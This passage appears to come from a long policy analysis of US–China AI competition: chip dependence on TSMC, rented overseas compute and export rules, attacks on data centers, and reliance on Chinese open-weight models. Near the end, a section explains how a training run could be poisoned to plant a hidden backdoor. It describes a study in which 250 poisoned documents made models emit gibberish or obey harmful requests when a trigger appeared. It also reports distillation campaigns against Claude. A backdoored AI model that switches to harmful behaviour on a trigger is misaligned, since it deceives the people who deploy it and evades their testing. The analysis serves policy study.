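Thompson therefore wants China to depend on Taiwan again. He would let Huawei order chips from TSMC and let other Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best accelerators, but he would tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment. The tighter controls would serve the same goal, because SMIC would fall further behind without foreign machines and Chinese companies would have more reason to buy from TSMC. He would also subsidize factories in the United States, including Intel's, to make American companies less dependent on Taiwan.

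Thompson concedes the obvious objection that this would strengthen Chinese AI. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". ICLE sets out the case for controls, which is that a country needs many chips to run AI as well as to train it, so without those chips China could copy the best American models and still make little use of them. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's problem was the ban on chips, never money.

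ICLE thinks the choice depends mainly on how soon AI transforms the economy and military power. If that takes two or three years, controls could keep China behind while it matters most. If it takes ten or more, China will have time to build its own chip industry, and American companies will have lost sales for little benefit. But a short timeline doesn't clearly favor Amodei, because it would also give Beijing its strongest motive to attack Taiwan. The choice then depends on whether China is more dangerous with plenty of chips or with little to lose from attacking TSMC, and that depends on how much an attack would hurt China.

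### What China would lose if TSMC stopped

According to the denial model of physical strikes, China would severely damage its own chip buildout by attacking American supply, because TSMC makes the Nvidia chips that China imports or smuggles.

Thompson could still be right. Nvidia supplied about a third of the accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. If TSMC stopped production and Nvidia shared out its remaining chips as before, China would lose roughly a third of its new accelerators and the United States nearly all of them. China's loss would be more serious than that share suggests, because Nvidia's chips matter most for training. But a government that cared only about its position relative to the United States might still consider an attack that stopped TSMC worthwhile. The attack would look much worse to a government that wanted Chinese AI to grow as fast as possible and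 cared less about American progress.

China would also lose much more than accelerators. Christensen (2023), a political scientist, argues in *Mutually Assured Disruption* that shared production has helped to keep the peace in East Asia. About 70 percent of Taiwan's exports to the mainland are electronics and telecommunications goods, which Chinese factories build into their own products. When Beijing has punished Taiwan with trade sanctions, it has mostly targeted goods such as fruit and soft drinks. Sanctions are much milder than war, and Christensen admits that it is hard to prove what would have happened without the trade. Still, the pattern suggests that Beijing avoids harming its own electronics industry. Making AI chips at home removes only part of that restraint.

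Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, offer a different reason why China might hold back. TSMC needs Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software to make advanced chips, so an invader would probably capture factories it could not operate, which makes conquest less profitable. This dependence doesn't protect TSMC from an attacker who only wants to deprive American companies of chips, because that attacker doesn't need working factories. Thompson considers this kind of attack in *TSMC Risk*, where he notes that Chinese missiles could destroy TSMC without an invasion.

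A blockade would fall between the two. China could let ships carry finished chips to the mainland and stop those bound for America. But TSMC also depends on imported fuel and chemicals, and if China stopped those, it would cut off its own companies too. According to the denial model paper, a blockade could also backfire by frightening Washington into pooling America's computing power.

### Whether the dependence can be restored

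In January 2026 Thompson repeated the argument in *TSMC Risk* and welcomed the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell more chips to China. Beijing's response to the H200 has since exposed a weakness in the proposal, because a seller can't make a country dependent again if that country's government has decided to buy domestic chips.

Tighter equipment controls would also achieve less as Chinese toolmakers improve. Thompson accepted in 2025 that a ban might encourage China to develop its own machines, but thought the risk worth taking. The first Chinese immersion DUV machines suggest that this risk was larger than most analysts believed. If they work well, a ban would slow SMIC for a shorter time and do less to push Huawei back toward TSMC. China still depends on foreign machines enough that a ban would hurt it now.

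Most of *TSMC Risk* is about a different danger, that TSMC builds too few factories. The company's investment fell in both 2023 and 2024, then rose to $41 billion in 2025, with $52 billion to $56 billion planned for 2026. A new factory takes two to three years to build, so the extra money will add little capacity before 2028. Thompson doubts that companies will spend much to protect themselves against a war that may never happen. He thinks the chip shortage is more likely to make them support Samsung or Intel as a rival to TSMC, which would also reduce their dependence on Taiwan.

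The other way to reduce it is to move TSMC's production. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's first factory in Arizona was making 4-nanometer chips at a profit. TSMC planned to start installing equipment in the second factory at the end of 2026 and in the third in September 2027. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that TSMC began building a fifth factory on December 4, 2026, as part of a $265 billion project, and wants to mass-produce 3-nanometer chips at the second from late 2027.

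AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) describes chips for Apple's products, so some of the Arizona output is not for AI data centers. In January 2026 Thompson noted that chips made in Arizona still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Until TSMC can package enough of them in the United States, an attack on its Taiwanese plants could halt production of accelerators even if their dies were made in Arizona.

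Factories in Arizona reduce what China could gain by attacking Taiwan, because an attack would delay American AI for less time, but they don't make China any more dependent on Taiwan. If China attacked the Arizona factories directly, it would be striking American territory and could expect much harsher retaliation. But moving production to Arizona may also weaken Taiwan's protection. A United States that needed Taiwan less might be less willing to fight for it, so China would have less to fear from attacking. Thompson sees some truth in the complaint that Taiwan uses TSMC to make sure the United States will defend it. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) warns against letting American reliance on Taiwan's chips become a trap.

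### A cyberattack on a chip factory

An accident in August 2018 suggests that a cyberattack on TSMC could do much less damage than missiles, a blockade or an invasion, which most writing about the company assumes would close its factories for months or years. TSMC's staff installed a new tool and connected it to the company's network without first checking it for viruses. The tool carried a variant of the WannaCry worm, which spread to other tools in several of TSMC's Taiwanese factories and stopped part of their production.

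The outage began on August 3, and TSMC had restored all the affected tools by August 6. It first told investors that the outage would cut that quarter's revenue by about 3 percent, or roughly $250 million, and that it would make up the delayed shipments the following quarter. It later recorded a loss of NT$2.6 billion (about $85 million), which was about 0.25 percent of its revenue for the year.

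The cost was small, but nobody had aimed the worm at TSMC. A saboteur who knew the factories could target tools that are hard to replace, or change their settings so slightly that engineers discovered the faulty chips only weeks later. Even then, the buildings and most of the machines would survive. If a cyberattack stopped all production for two weeks, American companies would lose about 4 percent of a year's new accelerators, and might recover some of them later. A missile attack could deprive them of several years' supply. A cyberattack on TSMC would therefore harm China much less than a war would, but China would also gain much less from it.

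Huawei and Apple were both among TSMC's largest customers in 2018, so a longer outage would have hurt leading companies in both China and the United States. The same outage today would delay Nvidia's chips, while Huawei would still get chips from SMIC. This is an example, at the scale of a cyberattack, of the change that worries Thompson.

The way the worm got in also matters for blowback, because TSMC and SMIC buy tools from some of the same companies. If hackers hid malicious code in a toolmaker's software, it could reach factories on both sides. China is most exposed in lithography, where nearly all its machines are foreign. Export controls provide some protection by accident. They limit the help Americans may give advanced Chinese factories, so a harmful update from an American toolmaker might never reach SMIC's best production lines. An attacker could also limit the damage to one company's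 factories, as with Stuxnet.

If the United States attacked SMIC's network, the blowback would be very small. The lines that make Huawei's dies supply few, if any, American companies, and foreign toolmakers might sell replacement parts if export controls allowed it. SMIC also makes older chips for ordinary products, so the attackers would have to avoid damaging those lines to keep from hurting foreign buyers. The gain could be larger than from disabling one data center, because Huawei has no other foundry that could quickly replace SMIC. Retaliation would be a greater risk to the United States than blowback, since China could cut off rare earths again.

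## Rented computing and data centers abroad

Many accelerators made by TSMC end up in countries that neither designed them nor use them. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway from the British company Nscale. ByteDance accounted for nearly three-quarters of Nscale's sales in 2025 (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*). If American hackers disabled the Norwegian site to slow ByteDance's AI, they would be attacking a British company whose backers include Nvidia, on the territory of a NATO ally.

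An outsider would have trouble finding out whose AI the site runs. ByteDance signed the deal through a Singaporean subsidiary called Spring. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale's filings for an American share listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. When customers are hidden like this, an attacker may not realize that hitting the site would hurt its own country's companies, so the risk of blowback restrains it less.

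### How Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips

Export controls left Chinese companies freer to rent chips than to buy them. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), the United States has since November 2023 required a license to send advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even in a third country. But for nearly twenty years the government had not treated renting out computing power as an export, according to the legal site Mondaq. ByteDance therefore needed a license to buy Nvidia's best chips for a data center in Malaysia, but could rent the same chips there from a Malaysian owner without one. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Chinese companies typically leased capacity in data centers owned and run by non-Chinese companies.

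ByteDance planned a much larger deal in Malaysia than the one in Norway. In March 2026 it intended to use about 36,000 B200 chips there, worth more than $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder. The operator, Aolani Cloud, had until then run only about $100 million worth of hardware, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). Nvidia had no objection and said the deal complied with the export controls of the time, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*.

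Nscale has other Chinese customers. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) describes deals at different stages with ByteDance, Tencent and others.

| Chinese customer | Operator | Country | Chips | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Nscale | Norway | 2,304 B200s | Rented | Dina |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | Planned in March 2026 | The Decoder |
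| ByteDance | Not named | Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200s | In talks in early 2026 | The Decoder |
| Tencent | Nscale | Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s | Planned | EconoTimes |

Alibaba's arrangements are harder to trace. Reuters reviewed internal records of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that the United States has blacklisted over the risk that it would divert Nvidia chips to China. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) summarizes 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 worth about $13.3 billion, though that total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. The records repeatedly list Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary as a customer. They include two refundable deposits from it in March 2025, of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion, for systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

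Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered servers from Aivres, a California supplier with ownership links to the Chinese server maker Inspur. Aolani also planned to buy from Aivres. In May 2025 Megaspeed recorded an agreement for 96 megawatts of data center capacity from the Malaysian company YTL. So a single Alibaba job could involve companies from four countries. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead or who used all the equipment, so the records are better evidence of how companies arranged such rentals than of how much computing power Alibaba received.

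### What an attack on a shared site would do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Malaysian company runs a data center with 10,000 accelerators. A Chinese laboratory rents 7,000 of them, an American software company rents 2,000, and a Malaysian bank rents 1,000. American hackers break into the cooling system's controls, the machines shut down to avoid overheating, and engineers need two weeks to restart everything.

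The Chinese laboratory's training run stops, and the laboratory has to wait or find other chips before resuming from its last saved copy. The American company and the bank lose their machines at the same time, and unless they have spare capacity elsewhere, their customers lose service too.

The operator can't charge for machines that don't work. A B300, a newer Nvidia chip, cost about $7 an hour to rent in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, if 10,000 chips were down for two weeks, the operator would lose about $23.5 million in rent, before any repairs or compensation.

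Malaysia would also become a party to the dispute, because foreign hackers had shut down a business on its territory and cut off one of its banks. It has a lot of investment to protect, having attracted 123.5 billion ringgit for data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Cancelling American projects in response would be retaliation, while the American software company's loss of service would be blowback.

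The hackers could avoid most of this by stealing the Chinese laboratory's passwords and damaging only its files. Large customers often rent a whole hall, so a fault in one hall's cooling might not affect anyone else. It isn't clear how often Chinese and American customers share a building. Nscale has signed large deals with Anthropic and Microsoft, but there is no public evidence that either uses the same site as ByteDance. An attack on the systems Nscale uses to run all its sites could still affect Anthropic and Microsoft.

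### The remote-access rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the US Commerce Department put into effect a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips that they can't buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports these chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule treats companies from Macau and from countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran, the same way.

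The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it covers data centers in Norway as well as Malaysia, and ByteDance can't avoid it by renting through Singapore. Data centers that serve such companies also have to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If Washington gets this information, it will know much better which data centers run Chinese work and who else an attack on them would harm.

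The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 rates about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000, so roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s reach the threshold. ByteDance's chips in Norway total about seven times that threshold. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) says that the threshold covers almost any AI data center. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among linked buildings.

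Operators that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Faisal (2026) reports in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* that Nscale will have to apply to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland. An operator that ignored the deadline might keep running its current chips but could lose access to newer ones, and few cloud companies could survive long without them.

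The rule also requires licenses for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged these countries to present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement, which gives American companies an advantage in building data centers there.

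Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to anonymous Reuters sources quoted in The Business Times. One source said the rule could delay the next large model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, until early 2027 or later, although that model was already behind schedule for other reasons. These forecasts are uncertain because the sources are anonymous and Washington may grant some licenses, but they suggest that leading Chinese laboratories still depended heavily on rented foreign chips in late 2026.

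If Moonshot is right, the United States can delay a Chinese laboratory by about six months by refusing a license. Causing the same delay through sabotage would be much riskier. But refusing a license works only while Chinese developers want to use American chips. Once a laboratory trains its models in China on Huawei's chips, sabotage becomes one of the few ways left to slow it down.

### What changes when Chinese customers leave

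Suppose the Chinese laboratory in the Malaysian example moves its work to a data center in China that has no foreign customers, and the American company takes over the 7,000 chips the laboratory was using. The table shows how many of each user's chips an attack would stop before and after the move.

| Attack | Attacker's side | Rival's side | Malaysian bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: United States attacks the shared site | 2,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
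| Before: China attacks the shared site | 7,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| After: United States attacks the site in China | 0 | 7,000 | 0 |
| After: China attacks the site in Malaysia | 0 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

After the move, an American attack on the Chinese laboratory no longer interrupts American or Malaysian work, and the Malaysian operator loses nothing. China's position changes even more. Before the move, a Chinese attack would have stopped more Chinese chips than American ones, so it would have made no sense. Afterward, China could stop 9,000 American chips without interrupting any Chinese work, though the attack would still harm a Malaysian bank and risk a quarrel with Malaysia.

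Operators in Asia have begun to look for such replacements. The head of Liquid Compute, which tracks rental prices, said data centers there were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, 2026). The price of renting a B300 fell by 7 percent between the end of October and November 24. The drop is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but a few weeks of prices can't establish the cause. Malaysia has separately advised operators not to serve seven companies blacklisted by the United States, including Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026).

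Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating Chinese customers from others, because of how the rule counts linked data centers. That would expose fewer American and European co-tenants to an attack on Chinese work. Small rentals could have the opposite effect by spreading Chinese work among more foreign-owned buildings. A Chinese company might rent 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below the limit at every one, provided none had many other Chinese customers. That would be a poor way to train a large model, but it could work for running one.

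The loss of foreign co-tenants probably matters less for the United States than the example suggests. Washington was never likely to sabotage a data center in Norway when it could pressure the operator or ask the Norwegian government for help. The loss matters more for Chinese attacks on large cloud companies, because such attacks risked harming those companies' Chinese customers.

### American and Chinese clouds in each other's markets

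The rule covers only advanced AI chips, so Chinese online shops, game publishers and manufacturers can still rent ordinary servers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google to reach customers abroad. A Chinese cyberattack that took down one of those companies' clouds for a week would interrupt Chinese exports as well as American business, a smaller version of the national blackout that Nye describes.

American cloud companies have also rented AI chips to Chinese customers. Before the new rule, Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft offered Nvidia-powered servers outside China to Chinese businesses, including AI start-ups. The remote-access rule has no general exemption for American operators abroad, so large rentals like these should now need a license as well. Chinese developers will still want some computing abroad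 for their foreign users, because apps respond faster when the chips are nearby. ByteDance, for example, has more than a dozen AI apps, according to The Decoder.

Amazon and Microsoft rely on local companies to run their cloud services in China. Sinnet and NWCD run Amazon's two Chinese cloud regions, and 21Vianet runs Microsoft's services. An American attack on these separate services would not spread through the network to customers in the United States, but it would interrupt work at the Chinese branches of American multinationals. Amazon and Microsoft might also lose fees and the trust of Chinese customers.

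Other American companies use Chinese clouds directly. Chinese law requires them to keep some kinds of data in the country, and foreign servers are often slow to reach from there. Apple, for example, stores Chinese users' iCloud data with a company in Guizhou province. There is no public count of American companies on Alibaba's or Tencent's clouds, so it's hard to estimate how much an attack on those clouds would hurt them. Disabling a site that only trains models probably wouldn't affect them, but if hackers took down Alibaba's whole cloud, the companies that use it could lose payments, apps and internal records.

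### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

The best evidence of what happens to co-tenants comes from a physical attack. On March 1, 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. According to Amazon's account in Fortune (2026), drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it.

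Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", separate groups of data centers, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes knocked two of the Emirates' three zones offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. A customer that had divided its work between two zones could have lost both. Rented servers, file storage and databases were among the services that failed. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported about 60 affected services.

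People and businesses in the region lost access to banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon had to repair the buildings and restore their power, and that it expected a "prolonged" recovery. On March 24, Amazon confirmed another disruption in Bahrain after drone attacks and was helping customers move to its servers elsewhere, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). Amazon has not published the total losses or said how they are divided among the company, its insurers and its customers.

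Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because of American military work there, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The US military uses Amazon's cloud, including for an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, argues that housing military and commercial customers at the same site has become a liability. Commercial customers such as banks and delivery companies may not know that they share a site with the military.

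About a month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible targets in the Gulf, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. It never carried out its later threat against the Stargate data center, perhaps because it feared the response, lacked the means or was only bluffing. More American computing is due to move within Iran's range. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes a May 2025 agreement under which the Emirates plan a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Such sites would also let China attack American AI without striking the United States itself.

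The strikes show that a government at war may attack a commercial data center even if most of the center's customers have nothing to do with the fighting, but not that China or the United States would do the same in peacetime. Iran was already under attack, so it had less to fear from retaliation, and American sanctions had left it with few ties to Amazon. It did risk its trade with the Emirates, where Dubai has long been one of its main trading centers.

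Iran may also have wanted the co-tenants to suffer, since their losses put pressure on Gulf governments that host American forces. A saboteur who only wanted to delay a rival's AI model would see the same losses as a drawback. Hackers can also hide their identity and target a single customer, both of which are hard to do with a drone. The Gulf strikes are more useful for judging the damage once an attacker has decided to shut down a whole site. If hackers disabled two of three zones, the same banks and delivery apps would stop working, though probably for days instead of weeks if the machines survived.

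## Open-weight models and copied model outputs

When hackers shut down a data center, its tenants immediately lose access to their machines. An attack on the developer of an open-weight model disrupts the model's users less, because each of them can keep a copy. A computing shortage at Moonshot in July 2026 illustrates the difference. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked computing power, according to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). A week later it published K3's weights, the parameters the model had learned in training, and anyone with enough chips could then run K3 without Moonshot.

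If an attacker had destroyed Moonshot's data centers the next day, the companies that had downloaded K3 would still have had it. But they would have depended on Moonshot for later versions and for fixes to any faults. Customers of Moonshot's hosted service would have lost access to K3 itself.

### If saboteurs ruined a Chinese training run

Suppose American hackers ruin the training run for Moonshot's next model, and an American company sells a legal assistant built on the current one. The San Francisco company Harvey does something similar with Tenet, its adaptation of K3.

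The company loses nothing on the day of the attack and its customers notice no change, because its copy runs on its own machines or on those of an American cloud company. Even if the hackers took down Moonshot's whole network, American companies that used Moonshot's hosted service could move to another host that runs the same weights. People who use Moonshot's app would be worse off, because the app depends on Moonshot's servers.

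Six months later, the company is still using a Moonshot model it had expected to replace with the next version by then. Its competitors may have upgraded to better closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average. If Moonshot had the best open model and no other laboratory released a better one, a six-month delay would increase the lag to about ten months. The company would also have to fix any faults in the old model on its own. It can do that because it has the weights, but it may not have the engineers.

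Switching to another model might take Harvey about two months, during which it could keep selling the old product. Harvey spent about that long training K3 on some 1,750 simulated legal work environments, according to *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (吴, 2026), a report by China's state news agency. Tenet fully completes nearly twice as many legal tasks as the original K3, so Harvey would not want to give up that training. But it owns the simulations and could use them again with a different model.

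The company would have several models to choose from. Z.AI and DeepSeek publish open-weight models, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the American start-up Reflection AI released its first, Beam, in October. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, many developers publish open-weight models, but most users choose only a few. An attack on a popular laboratory could therefore send many American companies looking for a replacement at once. Unlike chip buyers, they would not compete for a limited supply, because anyone can copy the model files.

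They could also pay for a closed American model, which would probably be better but cost much more. A technology executive quoted in ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) compared paying a handful of cents per million tokens, the word fragments that developers charge for, with paying $30 to $50. A company that generated 2 billion tokens a month would pay $1,000 at 50 cents per million and $60,000 at $30. The increase could ruin a small start-up, but it would have little effect on the American economy unless thousands of companies had to switch. The total cost would be larger if the hackers attacked several Chinese laboratories at once, which they would probably need to do to delay China's AI by much.

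### How much American companies rely on Chinese models

Several American companies have built products on Chinese models, and 吴 names some of them along with a British one.

| Company | Product | Chinese model | What the company used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey (US) | Tenet | Kimi K3 | Weights |
| Cursor (US) | Composer 2 and 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Weights |
| Cognition (US) | Software engineering model | A Kimi model | Weights |
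| Cosine (UK) | Software engineering model | A Kimi model | Weights |
| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling | DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek's design, text generated by Kimi |

Chinese state media have reason to advertise these cases, but Cursor and Harvey disclosed the origin of their models themselves. American developers also have few comparable domestic models. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) quotes an AI policy researcher who thinks it unfortunate that America lags behind in the most advanced open-weight models.

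Figures for the whole market are less reliable. In the month to late July 2026, the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were all Chinese, according to ABC News. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to reduce costs. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded Kimi more than 930,000 times in the week after K3's release, including about 86,000 times in the United States. Those appear to be app downloads, so they count users who rely on Moonshot's servers. Even downloads of the weights would be a poor measure of dependence, since a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

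American companies described their dependence on Chinese models in July 2026, when the White House was considering restricting them. 虎嗅网's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, summarizes two open letters against a ban. Nvidia, Microsoft and others signed one. In the other, 179 start-ups warned that nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had products running directly on Chinese open-weight models. The article also reports that 80 percent of the American open-source AI start-ups pitching to the investment firm a16z built on Chinese models, and that Chinese models' share of American use had reached as much as 46 percent.

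These numbers probably overstate the dependence. The survey came from opponents of a ban, and the a16z figure covers only start-ups that had already chosen open models. The 46 percent, like the OpenRouter ranking, probably reflects developers who shop around for cheap models more than large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, the named products show that some well-known American companies would notice if they couldn't use Moonshot's next release.

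Companies that need the best model are less likely to use a Chinese one. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train their models for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. An attack on Moonshot would matter little for demanding work, because the best substitute is an American model that is already better.

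A recent release may change how much American companies have to lose. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and by December 3 the model led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). As more American companies build on the model, more of them will have an interest in Moonshot's survival.

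Alibaba, by contrast, launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November without publishing the weights, Bloomberg reported. An American company that used Qwen4-Max would lose access as soon as Alibaba's servers failed. But fewer American companies are likely to use it, partly because the US government has designated Alibaba a "Chinese military company", which Alibaba disputes, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed therefore exposes each American user more, but probably reduces the total blowback from an attack on Alibaba.

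### Poisoning a model that others will download

Corrupting a training run can spread damage further than wrecking it, because a wrecked run leaves the laboratory with nothing to publish. If nobody notices the corruption, the laboratory publishes the flawed model, and companies around the world install it, including some in the hackers' own country. In the formula for damage through shared software, r, the chance that the harmful code reaches a vulnerable computer, would be close to 1, because users download the new model on purpose.

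Such a flaw could go unnoticed if it were a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the model would probably pass them.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much corrupted data an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a model. Earlier researchers had assumed attackers needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models learn from more text, so they seemed harder to poison.

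The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of them on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. The other 36, all from the two smaller sizes, received half or twice that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

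The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. The researchers measured success by comparing how unpredictable a model's text was with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant the text was noticeably damaged, and every successful attack produced an increase of more than 200.

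They found the same pattern when they gave finished models further training. In one test, they taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to the models that states would want to sabotage. The Business Times reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, builds on a model with 750 billion parameters. That is almost 60 times as many as the largest model in the experiment had. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior, and a subtler one might need more poisoned data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and the earlier studies they cite are inconclusive. In a separate experiment,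 they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

Help Net Security takes the finding to mean that contaminating a rival's training data is a form of sabotage that takes few resources. The attack needs few documents, but the attacker must still get them into the right dataset. Putting them on the public web could cause severe blowback, because American and Chinese developers collect much of the same text. An American laboratory that collected the same 250 documents could not count on its larger dataset to dilute them.

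Breaking into one laboratory's private data would be harder but would confine the flaw to that laboratory's models. The flaw could still reach the attacker's country if the laboratory published the weights. For example, a flaw in a Kimi model could end up in an American legal assistant, while one in Qwen4-Max would stay with Alibaba's customers. The American company's own training might weaken the flaw, but the company could not count on that.

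The attackers might choose a trigger that rarely arises in their own country, much as Stuxnet's designers restricted the damage to particular controllers. Their government could also warn its companies not to install the new model, but warning hundreds of companies would probably reveal the operation. A general ban on the rival's models would protect them without revealing it.

As long as a backdoor stays hidden, it also does little to delay a rival. To make the rival doubt its models, the attacker has to use the backdoor or let someone discover it. If the model is open-weight, American companies that built on it would then have to check or replace their own products.

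### What Chinese laboratories take from American models

Chinese laboratories in turn depend on American models, whose outputs they use for training. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three of these laboratories exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it sought |
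|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, coordinating tools |

Anthropic identified them from internet addresses and other account data. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training a model. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to eWeek.

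Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports export controls against China, so it has reason to stress the threat. Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have since made similar accusations in a joint advisory (2026) that names those four laboratories as well as StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation the core of the laboratories' development strategy and say Beijing was probably aware of it. China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a normal technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

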